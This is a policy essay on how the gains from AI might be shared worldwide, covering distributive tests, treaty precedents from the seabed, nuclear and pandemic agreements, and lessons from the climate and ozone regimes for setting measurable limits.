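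2. Developers who can do enormous good at a comparatively small cost to themselves ought to do it.
3. Birthplace is a matter of luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country, and technology could make such chances fairer.
4. Every invention draws on knowledge, public money and labour that other people contributed, and those people should get something back.
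5. The rules of the world economy unfairly favour rich countries. Technology companies profit from those rules, so they should help to put this right.

The first argument no longer applies once people have the basics, and the second is open to the objection that frontier AI is very expensive to build. The fourth fits AI especially well because developers train their models on text and images that millions of people made. Whether it covers everyone is less clear, since a fisherman on a remote island may have contributed nothing that anyone could trace. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can trace individual contributions, so sharing widely is the best practical way to compensate people for them. That supports giving everyone something but leaves open how much. They also accept that inventors may deserve more, and reject only an exclusive right to benefit. Google DeepMind, where Gabriel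 works, could accept this conclusion and still make a large profit.

### Who belongs to the whole planet

The narrowest definition of "everyone" is all states. Governments can sign agreements, receive money and spend it on their citizens, so most international sharing goes through them. But a government can also keep the money, and a country can grow richer while many of its people become poorer. Counting all living people avoids this problem because people, unlike states, feel gains and losses. Evaluators would then need data on households and groups within each country, which poor countries often lack.

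Future generations have a claim because they will live with the results and cannot bargain over them. If they are included, evaluators would have to judge a path over a longer period. Including them would also favour saving part of the proceeds, as some oil-producing countries do, over paying everything out at once. The test of benefit does not need to protect future people from the worst outcomes, because the separate ceiling on irreversible harm already does.

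Many animals can suffer, and people depend on ecosystems, so there is a case for counting both animals and ecosystems too. AI could help farmers keep more animals more cheaply in worse conditions, which would count as progress on every measure of human income. Governments have sometimes put nature ahead of revenue. More than 40 support a moratorium on mining the deep seabed in international waters until researchers know more about the environmental risks, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

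The broadest definition of "everyone" would include AI systems themselves. If some AI systems can have good or bad experiences, developers would owe them some care when training, copying and deleting them. Researchers disagree about whether any system has such experiences or ever will. Counting AI systems as beneficiaries would also create a loophole, because they are easy to copy. A developer could run a billion contented copies of a model and claim that the world was much better off, even if no human had benefited.

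A workable criterion would require that all living people benefit, and would treat the interests of animals, ecosystems and possibly AI systems as limits on how developers may produce those benefits. This would stop anyone from using one group's gains to hide another's losses, but it wouldn't settle how much an animal or an AI system matters.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a group of people has an average income of 10 today. Without further AI, growth of 2% a year would bring it to about 12 in ten years. On present trends, AI takes over some of the work the group does for foreign customers, and the group's average income falls to 9. In an unrestrained race between AI companies, it falls to 7.

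A path that leaves the group with an income of 11 makes it richer than it is today, and richer than it would be under present trends or the race, but poorer than if nobody had developed AI any further. Each comparison can be correct, and someone promoting the path will naturally quote the most flattering one.

A government can sensibly use present trends as a baseline for judging whether a new policy would help. But if those trends include a race between AI companies, they are a poor baseline for a company in that race, because it would be taking credit for choosing not to do harm.

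Someone who claims that AI itself benefits everyone has to compare the outcome with a world without further AI. Economists can't observe that world, but they could estimate it from growth before AI spread or from comparisons of similar regions that adopted AI at different times. These estimates will be rough, so they would be weak support for a claim that a group has gained 1%.

### Six tests on four groups

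In a hypothetical world, four equally large groups have average incomes of 100, 40, 20 and 10, which would stay the same without further AI. AI changes them to 150, 48, 21 and 9. The poorest group loses because companies in richer countries used to buy its cheap labour and now use AI instead. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) recounts a warning by the economists Korinek and Stiglitz that AI may undo the strategy by which poor countries with low wages have caught up.

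One test is whether **total income** has risen. It goes from 170 to 228, a rise of 34%, so the path passes easily, but the richest group receives 50 of the extra 58. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* discusses one of the principles that AI researchers adopted at Asilomar, California, in 2017. In it, the philosopher Patrick Lin raises a deeper problem with this test, which is that anyone who cares only about the total could approve of severely harming a few people if it made the rest happier. The principle's wording, "as many people as possible", has a similar weakness, because three groups out of four may well be as many as possible.

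The path fails the test that nobody ends up worse off, because the last group falls from 10 to 9. Applied to individuals, this test would block almost everything, since every major technology has put somebody out of work.

**Nobody worse off after compensation.** If the richest group pays 2 to the poorest, incomes become 148, 48, 21 and 11, and every group is better off than before. The payment is only 4% of the richest group's gain. Economists often use a weaker version, the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers. Our path passes that version even if the rich never pay anything and the poorest group is left with 9.

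**Priority to the worst off.** The strict form counts only the poorest group, so the path fails without the payment and passes with it. A softer form counts everyone but gives more weight to the poor, so the result depends on the weights. Without the payment, the path passes if an extra unit of income counts ten times as much for someone with a tenth of the income, but fails if it counts a hundred times as much. An evaluator should therefore publish the weights before seeing the results.

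One test is whether everyone reaches a guaranteed minimum income. Suppose people need 12 to live decently. If the richest group pays the poorest group 2, the poorest has only 11, so the richest would have to pay 3. This test permits any amount of inequality above the minimum.

**No wider gap.** The richest group starts with 10 times the income of the poorest and ends with almost 17 times, or 13.5 times after the payment of 2. To keep the ratio at 10, it would have to pay about 5.5. To keep the difference in income at 90, it would have to pay 30, divided between the two poorest groups, which would leave incomes of 120, 48, 30 and 30. The richest group would still be 20 better off than before AI. The gap should never be the only test, because a disaster that halved everyone's income would leave the ratio unchanged and make the difference smaller.

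| Test | No payment | Richest group pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger total | Pass (170 to 228) | Pass (170 to 228) |
| Nobody worse off before compensation | Fail (10 to 9) | Fail (10 to 9) |
| Nobody worse off after compensation | Fail (10 to 9) | Pass (10 to 11) |
| Poorest group gains | Fail (10 to 9) | Pass (10 to 11) |
| Minimum of 12 for all | Fail (9) | Fail (11) |
| No wider gap, as a ratio | Fail (10 to 16.7) | Fail (10 to 13.5) |

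The arithmetic is correct only if the payments do not shrink the total. Very high taxes on AI profits might discourage investment, so the larger payments could cost more than they appear to. But a payment of 2 out of a gain of 50 is unlikely to stop anyone from building a profitable technology.

Averages for large groups can also hide losses. The third group gains 1 on average, but half of its members might gain 6 while the other half lose 4. Evaluators should therefore divide people finely enough to find the likely losers, for instance by occupation, region and sex.

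Anyone who says that a path "benefits everyone" is promising at least that every such group ends up better off, counting only payments that are actually made. One person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day, so there is also a strong case for a guaranteed minimum. Whether it is acceptable for the gap between rich and poor to widen is more debatable, because some people object to inequality itself and others only to the power it gives the rich over the poor.

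### What income leaves out

A path could pass all six tests and still leave people worse off in ways that income does not measure, such as by denying them a say. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises AI for everyone and adds that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone, which calls for democratic processes. A country that received generous payments but had no influence over the systems running its schools and courts would have only half of what he describes. Who may speak for the affected people is a separate question.

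Dependence on foreign AI suppliers also matters. Suppose a country's hospitals rely on an AI system that a foreign company runs from abroad. Patients get better care and the economy grows, just as they would with a domestic system, until the company raises its price or its government cuts off access during a dispute. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) warns that leading AI states may use such dependence to influence the countries they supply. One possible indicator is how long a country could keep essential services running if its largest AI supplier withdrew.

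Some harms are local. A data centre takes electricity and water from the area around it, while its users and shareholders may live on other continents. National income can rise while a nearby town pays more for power or has less water in a dry summer, so evaluators would have to check local bills and water supplies. Companies can agree to compensate such communities, but *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that collecting money efficiently does not make its distribution fair. Communities that supply labour, data or infrastructure also need representation.

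It would be safer to set separate minimum standards for income, access, influence and local harm, and require an AI development path to meet them all, than to combine them into one score. In a combined score, a large enough payment could offset a town's lack of drinking water.

### What three treaties promised and delivered

Governments have tried to turn shared benefit into a legal duty before. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the "common heritage of humankind", according to the UN World Ocean Assessment's *Mineral resources*. Governments wrote his idea into the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982. No state may claim this seabed, and Article 140 requires mining there to benefit mankind as a whole (United Nations, *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*). The International Seabed Authority manages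 the minerals on humanity's behalf.

Fifty-nine years after Pardo's speech, nobody has received a share of any mining revenue, because there is none. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts but, according to Greenpeace (2026), has never approved one for commercial mining. Its Council left the mining rules unfinished in March 2026, with benefit sharing among the unresolved issues, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026). In July the Council was still discussing how humankind as a whole should benefit (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). The annual session then ended without agreed rules, according to the German news report *Tiefseebergbau* (2026).

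The Authority's finance committee published its first draft framework for sharing revenue only in 2024. *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* explains that even after mining starts, the first income would go to the Authority's running costs and to developing countries whose mineral exports suffer. In *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, Bombaka and Tippet calculate that current proposals would give developing countries virtually nothing. Greenpeace, which opposes the mining, commissioned their study, but the Authority's officials also expect little early revenue.

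The United States, which never joined the convention, has begun its own licensing process. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied under American law to mine in international waters and expects a decision by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). In *The plume carries no flag*, Mathlouthi (2026) argues that customary international law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution from such mining, since sediment clouds spread beyond the licensed area. However, that duty does not entitle anyone to royalties from the mining.

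The bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has delivered more. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has since helped poorer countries to treat cancer with radiation, breed better crops and control insect pests. However, the treaty mainly promises access and does not guarantee any country a reactor or money. The IAEA relies largely on voluntary contributions to fund its assistance.

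The newest attempt is the Pandemic Agreement, which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted on 20 May 2025. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous viruses and bacteria, and in return would get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Unlike the seabed convention, the agreement contains a percentage that anyone can check. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make a target of 20% of their production available to the WHO, with at least half donated and the rest affordably priced. The WHO would distribute it according to risk and need.

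The Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force. WHO says governments cannot sign and ratify it until they agree on an annex that sets out how the exchange will work. A draft was due at the World Health Assembly in May 2026, but negotiators needed more time, Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New 'Method'* reported. In September they were still working on which pathogens the system would cover and what laboratories and databases would have to do, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). They now aim to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

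The main dispute is over which side must trust the other first. Algeria, speaking for African countries, rejected "a system of access by design and benefit by convenience", as Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. The African countries want each country or region to keep control of its samples and data. A manufacturer would get access only after accepting the data's terms of use and signing a contract with the WHO to share the benefits. Others think companies could obtain the genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan replied that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having timely, lawful access that others can trace.

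In the nuclear and pandemic agreements, the poorer side had something to trade. Countries that renounced nuclear weapons gave up a real option, and the ozone treaty's fund, which pays poorer countries to comply, rests on a similar exchange. Virus samples are valuable to vaccine makers, though less so if their genetic sequences leak. Humanity's claim to the seabed is only a legal title, which a powerful country outside the convention can disregard. Countries that want a share of AI's gains therefore need to know what the leading companies and states want from them, which might be data, minerals, customers, sites for data centres or cooperation on safety rules.

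### Who uses AI and who earns from it

AI has spread faster than most technologies. More than a billion people, about one in eight worldwide, use conversational AI each week. In 2025, Clare and colleagues reported that people in over 150 countries had downloaded openly available models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models was falling rapidly. They give this as one reason deliberate sharing might prove unnecessary.

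*Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (Davison, 2026) reports that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2026. That is more than a quarter of the world's population, and cheaper models can't help them until they have a connection. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites estimates that poorer countries may lose fewer jobs to automation at first but have less of the infrastructure needed to gain from AI.

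Earnings from AI are far more concentrated than its use. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, as Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar points out in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). The profits, the best-paid jobs and much of the tax revenue therefore go first to two countries with less than a quarter of the world's people. Some of the money reaches other countries through pension funds and foreign suppliers, but people without savings have no direct share in it.

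None of these figures shows who is better off. Some users may get free medical advice while others waste their time, and a download may help a small business or replace a worker. To apply the six tests, researchers would need to follow the incomes and health of the same groups over time and compare them with the chosen baseline. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN scientific panel, said in the same article that the world also lacks good ways to steer AI's benefits so that everyone shares them.

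### Proposals for sharing the gains from AI

Clare and colleagues sort the proposals by what people would share. The first is the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and training for engineers. Several governments could run a joint computing centre, much as European countries share the particle physics laboratory CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poor countries. Sharing these resources appeals most to countries that want to build their own systems.

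The second option is to give people access to finished systems, for example by lowering prices in poorer countries. This is probably the easiest option to arrange, since companies already want more users, but it makes people more dependent on those companies.

The third option is to share money. A government or an international fund could own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to people around the world. Companies could also promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, which is called a windfall commitment. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a version in which a trust for all living people would receive a percentage of the returns from advanced AI.

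Suppose a company pledges half of any yearly profit above 1% of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the pledge costs nothing until profit exceeds $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned in a year. If profit reached $2.2 trillion, the company would owe $500 billion. Divided equally among everyone in the world, that would be about $60 each for the year. If it went only to the poorest tenth, each would get about $600, more than half of what someone living on $3 a day has in a year.

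The high trigger makes such a pledge easy to sign, but the money may come too late. In the four-group example, the poorest could lose income long before any one company earned a trillion dollars. A small fund that starts paying when a group's income falls would protect them better than a huge one that starts when a company becomes very rich. The two could work together, with the windfall pledge covering the case where AI companies come to own much of the world economy.

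*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* argues that the country where a leading company is based does not have the only legitimate claim to tax its profits, because workers, users, content creators and suppliers in many countries helped to create the value. It lists royalties, treaties and internationally governed funds among the ways to recognise these contributions but does not favour any of them.

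The AI for Good Global Commission takes a looser approach. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunications agency, launched it in July 2026 with more than 40 founding members, including political leaders and company executives. It aims to find practical ways to widen access to AI and ensure that developing countries take part. Such a group can connect people who own the technology with people who need it. But its announced aims include no percentage, deadline or duty to pay, so nobody can yet tell whether it has failed.

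Altman's principles have the same gap. He wants everyone to be able to have "an excellent life" and thinks governments may need new economic models to get there. He does not say how much of OpenAI's profit should go to people outside its home country, or at what point the company would admit that some group had lost out.

The seabed talks suggest that governments should agree on the formula along with the principle. The psychologist Joshua Greene gives another reason to agree early. He describes the Asilomar principle as a promise made before anyone knows who will own the most powerful AI, and people find it easier to accept a fair division when they might end up on the losing side. That uncertainty is disappearing as American and Chinese companies pull ahead. Their governments also increasingly see AI as a strategic asset, and *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025)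 identifies this view as a strong influence on how AI's benefits spread.

### Sharing benefits without spreading the danger

The most serious objection to wider access is that a system that can help people design medicines may also help them design biological weapons. Clare and colleagues list weapons and surveillance as possible misuses and add that more competitors could make the AI race less safe. Nuclear history supports the worry, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

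The objection applies unevenly to the three options. Sharing computing power and technical knowledge is the riskiest because the recipient can decide what to build with them. Access to a finished system is easier to supervise if the system stays on the developer's computers, where staff can monitor its use and block dangerous requests. Money and many products of AI carry little of this risk. For example, a laboratory can send a vaccine to every country without releasing the model that helped design it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make this point about any technology that can both help and harm, and in such cases they prefer to share tools and services instead of the underlying knowledge.

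Some sharing would make the world safer. Software that finds security holes before criminals do, or that detects a new disease early, protects both the country that gives it and the one that receives it. Clare and colleagues also suggest that a guaranteed share of the benefits could make the race less intense, because a country would lose less by coming second. Countries could also have to accept common safety rules to get access, as in the nuclear bargain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explores how control over computing power could support such agreements.

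Safer forms of access are usually easier for the supplier to withdraw, so a country that accepts them becomes more dependent. Contracts with several suppliers and long notice periods before withdrawal would help. So would letting countries run less dangerous models on their own computers, even if the most capable ones stay restricted.

Companies may also exaggerate a model's danger, because withholding it from terrorists keeps it from competitors too. A company that withholds a system should therefore have to name the dangerous capability and let outsiders examine the evidence. Real danger justifies withholding the model, but it doesn't justify the company keeping all the profits.

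## Turning a vague aim into a measurable limit: climate and ozone

Nobody can directly observe whether AI development stays below a ceiling on risk or meets a minimum standard of benefit. Governments have dealt with this problem before, in two treaties that protect the atmosphere. They started with a vague aim for the climate, spent more than thirty years turning it into numerical limits, and are about to exceed the best-known one. For ozone, they started with a list of chemicals, and the ozone layer is recovering.

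### From "dangerous" to two degrees

In May 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aimed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would "prevent dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". Article 2 in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* contains no number, but it gives some hints about what this means: ecosystems should have time to adapt naturally, food production should be safe, and economic development should be able to continue.

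Scientists could not supply the missing number alone. They can estimate how far the sea will rise at a given temperature, but whether the loss of a small island country counts as "dangerous interference" depends on how much people care about it. The IPCC (2007), the UN's climate science panel, accepted that the meaning of "dangerous" would change with scientific knowledge, social values and political priorities.

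The best-known derivation of the 2°C limit came in 1995 from the German Advisory Council on Global Change, which advises the German government. The council put the highest global average temperature in the recent geological past at about 16.1°C, reached in a warm period between ice ages, and added half a degree as a margin. The resulting ceiling of 16.6°C was about 2°C above the pre-industrial level. The 16.1°C figure came from climate historians, but the council itself chose the half-degree margin and the premise that people should keep the climate close to the one in which today's ecosystems developed.

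EU environment ministers adopted 2°C as a limit on global warming in 1996. When the leaders of the largest economies included it in the Copenhagen Accord in 2009, they attributed it to "the scientific view", although the IPCC has never named a safe temperature. The IPCC describes what is likely to happen at each level of warming and leaves governments to decide how much warming to accept.

Small island states thought 2°C was too high, and they won the addition of a lower figure to the Paris Agreement of 2015. The parties promised to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The IPCC did not publish its main comparison of the two limits until 2018. It expected 70–90% of warm-water coral reefs to disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C. Governments still had to decide whether saving the remaining reefs was worth the cost of cutting emissions faster.

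*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the negotiators also didn't specify how to tell when the world has reached 1.5°C. A single hot year is a poor test because natural swings can push the temperature up temporarily, as they did in 2024, when the global average was above 1.5°C. Scientists therefore use an average over several decades, according to UNEP, the UN Environment Programme. But a twenty-year average centred on today needs ten years of data that don't exist yet, so the world could pass the limit long before anyone could confirm it. To avoid the wait, Forster and colleagues estimate how much warming people have caused. They put it at 1.37°C in 2025, rising by 0.27°C per decade, which would bring it to 1.5°C around 2030.

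### How much carbon is left

Scientists can use a temperature limit to estimate a carbon budget, which is how much more carbon dioxide people could emit without exceeding that limit. They can do this because the warming from carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total amount that people have ever emitted. The budget doesn't specify how much coal anyone may burn, but it is a closer guide than the temperature limit.

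The calculation for 1.5°C starts from the human-caused warming in 2016–2025, which averaged 1.24°C. Forster and colleagues expect changes in other gases and in air pollution to add 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide. Their central estimate is that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds 0.45°C, so the budget in billions of tonnes is

(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10) ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360

This amount counts from the middle of the decade. By the end of 2025 people had emitted 213 billion tonnes of it, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost take up another 7 billion. That leaves about 140 billion tonnes, though the published figure is 130 billion because the inputs above are rounded. At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, the remainder would last a little over three years.

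All of this is for a 50% chance of success. The budget changes a great deal if governments want better odds:

| Chance of staying below the limit | Budget for 1.5°C | Budget for 1.7°C | Budget for 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 210 | 650 | 1,310 |
| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
| 83% | 30 | 300 | 690 |
| 90% | 10 | 250 | 600 |

*Billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2026.*

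For an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C, the world has less than nine months of current emissions left. Measurement can't show which row is right, because choosing a row means choosing how much risk to accept, as British regulators did when they set their limits for factories. Newspapers usually quote the 50% row, although few people would cross a bridge with that chance of collapsing.

The percentages also cover only the uncertainty about how strongly the temperature responds to carbon dioxide. Depending on how far people cut methane and other pollutants, the budgets could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the entire 50% budget for 1.5°C.

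A carbon budget can also shrink for reasons other than emissions. The 1.5°C budget has fallen by about 370 billion tonnes since 2020, the year from which the IPCC's last full assessment counted it. Emissions account for about 250 billion tonnes of that fall. Most of the rest came from revised scientific estimates, mainly of how much cooling the world will lose as it cleans up air pollution. A government that had planned to use its share by 2030 would find that share smaller than it expected.

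### Dividing the work among countries

The budget is for the whole world, and governments have never agreed how to divide it. They came closest in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. According to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the protocol set binding targets for 37 industrialised states and the European Union, which had to cut emissions to an average of 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. The United States never ratified it. A second round of targets covered 2013 to 2020 but did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

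In Paris, governments stopped trying to negotiate each country's share of emissions cuts. Each country now writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and is supposed to submit a more demanding one every five years. This brought in nearly every country, but it also let each government decide how much it owed for its past emissions or its wealth, and many decided in their own favour.

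A global stocktake every five years is meant to make up for this. Scientists add up the pledges and estimate what the temperature goal requires, and governments then negotiate the conclusions. At the end of the first stocktake, in December 2023, governments acknowledged that they were not collectively on track, and that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting emissions to 43% below the 2019 level by 2030 and 60% by 2035. But the stocktake covers only collective progress, so a government can agree that the world is off track without admitting that its own pledge is too weak.

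### Where warming and pledges stand in 2026

In its October 2026 report on the gap between pledges and goals, UNEP concluded that exceeding 1.5°C is "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). An earlier UNEP report had found that the world could stay within the carbon budget only if carbon dioxide emissions fell steadily to zero by 2031 (Health Policy Watch, *World Has Missed 1.5C Warming Target, UN Declares*). A straight-line decline from 42 billion tonnes a year to zero over six years would still emit 126 billion tonnes in total. Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were about the same as in 2024.

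UNEP now measures pledges against a path in which warming exceeds 1.5°C and later returns to it. On this path, warming has a 66% chance of peaking at no more than 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C or lower by 2100. Emissions would have to fall 18% below 2025 levels by 2030 and 45% by 2035. If countries kept all their current pledges, emissions would fall by 5–8% by 2030 and 11–15% by 2035.

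The new comparison makes the gap look smaller. UNEP's chart, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces, shows the 2035 pledges falling 16 billion tonnes a year short of the new path. They would have fallen 25 billion short of the old one. The difference of 9 billion tonnes comes from the change of path, not from lower emissions. UNEP had good reason to change paths because the old one assumed that cuts had begun in 2020.

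Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. Meeting the targets for 2030 and 2035 would lower that only to 2.6°C, and also keeping every long-term promise would lower it to 1.9°C. UNEP estimates 2.8°C under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). These projections are bad, but they are lower than the 3–3.5°C projected around the time of the Paris Agreement. A limit can still improve what governments do even if they miss it, though cheap solar panels probably account for much of this progress.

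Governments at the annual climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 failed to agree on its main political text (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). They also failed to agree on guidance about the features of national pledges, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). That item moves automatically to next year's agenda.

### The world court's reading of 1.5°C

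In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the request of the UN General Assembly. The court decided that 1.5°C is the "agreed primary temperature goal" of the Paris Agreement, even though the text seems to treat 2°C as the firmer limit. The judges pointed to decisions in 2021 and 2023 in which the parties had resolved to pursue 1.5°C, because a court has to take into account what the parties to a treaty later agree it means.

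The ICJ ruled that each country's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition, and that all the pledges together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It rejected the argument, made by many governments, that they could put whatever they liked in their pledges. A country that submits no pledge breaks its legal duty, but one that misses an adequate pledge may not have, provided it used all the means it had. The Court expects more of countries that are rich or have emitted a lot in the past.

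This is much stricter than most governments wanted, but it doesn't settle the old problem of how to divide the effort among countries. The pledges have to be adequate *together*, but each country has its own duty, and the Court gave no formula for working out a country's share. A government whose pledge looks weak can still reply that others should do more. Cornerstone Barristers' *Bigger than we thought it was going to be* notes that some people also questioned whether it was wise to give 1.5°C such weight when the world was about to pass it. The opinion isn't binding, but governments will probably find it harder to treat 2°C as the new target as warming nears 1.5°C.

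For AI, the opinion suggests that governments can begin with vague wording and make it stricter through later decisions. That worked for climate because the Paris Agreement is a treaty. The Call for Control is only a statement, so a court would have much less to interpret.

### Tolerable windows

The German council's 1995 calculation was an early use of what researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research later developed into the *tolerable windows approach*. This approach is the closest thing to a formal model of a safe path. It starts with the outcomes that people refuse to accept and turns each one into a limit, or guardrail. It then looks for every course of action that stays within all the guardrails for the whole period. People can choose among those courses on any grounds, such as cost or fairness. Most economic models instead look for the best path by weighing costs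 against benefits.

In mathematical terms, let x stand for the state of the world, such as its temperature, and u for what people do, such as how much they emit. A model f gives the rate at which the state changes, and h is a set of measures that rise above zero when something crosses a guardrail:

dx/dt = f(x, u, t), with h(x, u, t) ≤ 0 at every time t

The window consists of every course of action u that satisfies both conditions.

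Suppose people set two guardrails. They want a 67% chance of keeping warming below 2°C, which allows 860 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. They also refuse to cut emissions by more than 6% a year, because faster cuts would leave too many people without jobs or electricity. (The pandemic cut fossil fuel emissions by roughly 5% in 2020.) If emissions are 42 billion tonnes in the first year and then fall by a fixed percentage every year, the total is 42 billion tonnes divided by that percentage. Cuts of 4% a year lead to a total of 1,050 billion tonnes, which exceeds the 860 billion limit. Cuts of 5% lead to 840 billion and cuts of 6% to 700 billion, so both stay within the two guardrails.

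If emissions stayed at 42 billion tonnes a year for three years before the cuts began, cuts of 6% a year would still keep the total to 826 billion tonnes. After a four-year delay, the total would be 868 billion, which is over the limit, and people would have to accept faster cuts, more warming or worse odds. For a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, cuts of 6% a year are already too slow, because emissions would have to fall by about 32% a year.

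UNEP's new scenario uses a similar idea. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) explains that it minimises the size and length of the overshoot while staying within "feasibility and sustainability guardrails". The guardrails exclude paths that would work in theory but do unacceptable damage elsewhere, for example by planting trees on too much farmland.

Researchers often draw the window as a corridor showing the highest and lowest emissions possible each year. This chart is easy to misread, because a country that stayed just under the upper edge every year would eventually break the limit. The highest permissible emissions in 2035, for example, may depend on very steep cuts afterwards. Similarly, an AI developer would eventually exceed its overall risk limit if it took the maximum permitted risk with every release, on the assumption that later models would be safer.

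The approach suits AI because criteria for both safety and benefit can serve as limits. One limit could cap the probability of irreversible harm at 1 in 10,000 a year, and another could require that no large group of people end up worse off. A path that broke either limit would be unacceptable, however well it did on the other.

AI policy lacks the model f, which links actions to their effects. Climate scientists can estimate with reasonable confidence how much a tonne of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but nobody can do the same for how much a six-month delay or another thousand safety researchers would change the chance of an AI catastrophe. AI policy planners can still list the guardrails and look for actions that would close the window, such as releasing a model that nobody can recall. They can also say openly which guardrail they would relax if no path met them all. Without f, though,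 they shouldn't present the result as a calculation.

### How the ozone treaty worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, months before scientists confirmed that CFCs had caused the hole.

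The Montreal Protocol set dates for limiting eight chemicals: five CFCs and three related gases used in fire extinguishers. Its negotiators didn't try to define a dangerous level of interference with the ozone layer. Richer countries had to freeze their use of the CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Governments could check this from production, import and export figures, and could add the chemicals together because each was weighted by how much ozone it destroys.

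The first schedule was much too weak to stop chlorine from rising in the upper atmosphere. But the treaty was easy to tighten. Panels of scientists and engineers report to the parties at least every four years on the state of the ozone layer and on which substitutes are ready. The parties can then bring forward the deadline for any chemical already on the list. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough. The change binds all parties without new ratification. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Adding a new chemical is slower because each country has to ratify the change.

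The parties still had to make value judgements. They had to weigh the additional skin cancer from each year of delay against the cost of replacing equipment, and they allowed exceptions for uses they considered essential, such as asthma inhalers.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries about ten more years to meet most deadlines. A fund financed by richer countries has spent more than $4 billion since 1991 on the extra costs of switching away from the restricted chemicals. Seven richer and seven poorer countries run it. When a country falls behind, a committee usually agrees a new timetable with it and helps it find money, as happened when Russia missed the 1996 deadline. Penalties are possible but rare. The treaty also restricts trade in the chemicals it controls with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join would have lost suppliers and customers. Every member of the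 UN has joined. The Paris Agreement has no similar trade restriction, and the United States has left it.

Scientists can measure the result directly. In 2022 they expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic. CFCs and related chemicals also warm the planet, so the treaty has helped the climate. Forster and colleagues estimate that the remaining emissions in 2024 were equivalent to 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, well below the 1990s level, although the decline has slowed.

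### What AI shares with ozone

Ozone was an easier problem than climate. CFCs were a small part of the economy, while fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy. A few large chemical companies, led by DuPont, made most of the CFCs and could also sell the replacements. DuPont had slowed its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and sped it up when regulation looked likely again. The substitutes helped make the treaty possible, and they were developed partly because a treaty was in prospect.

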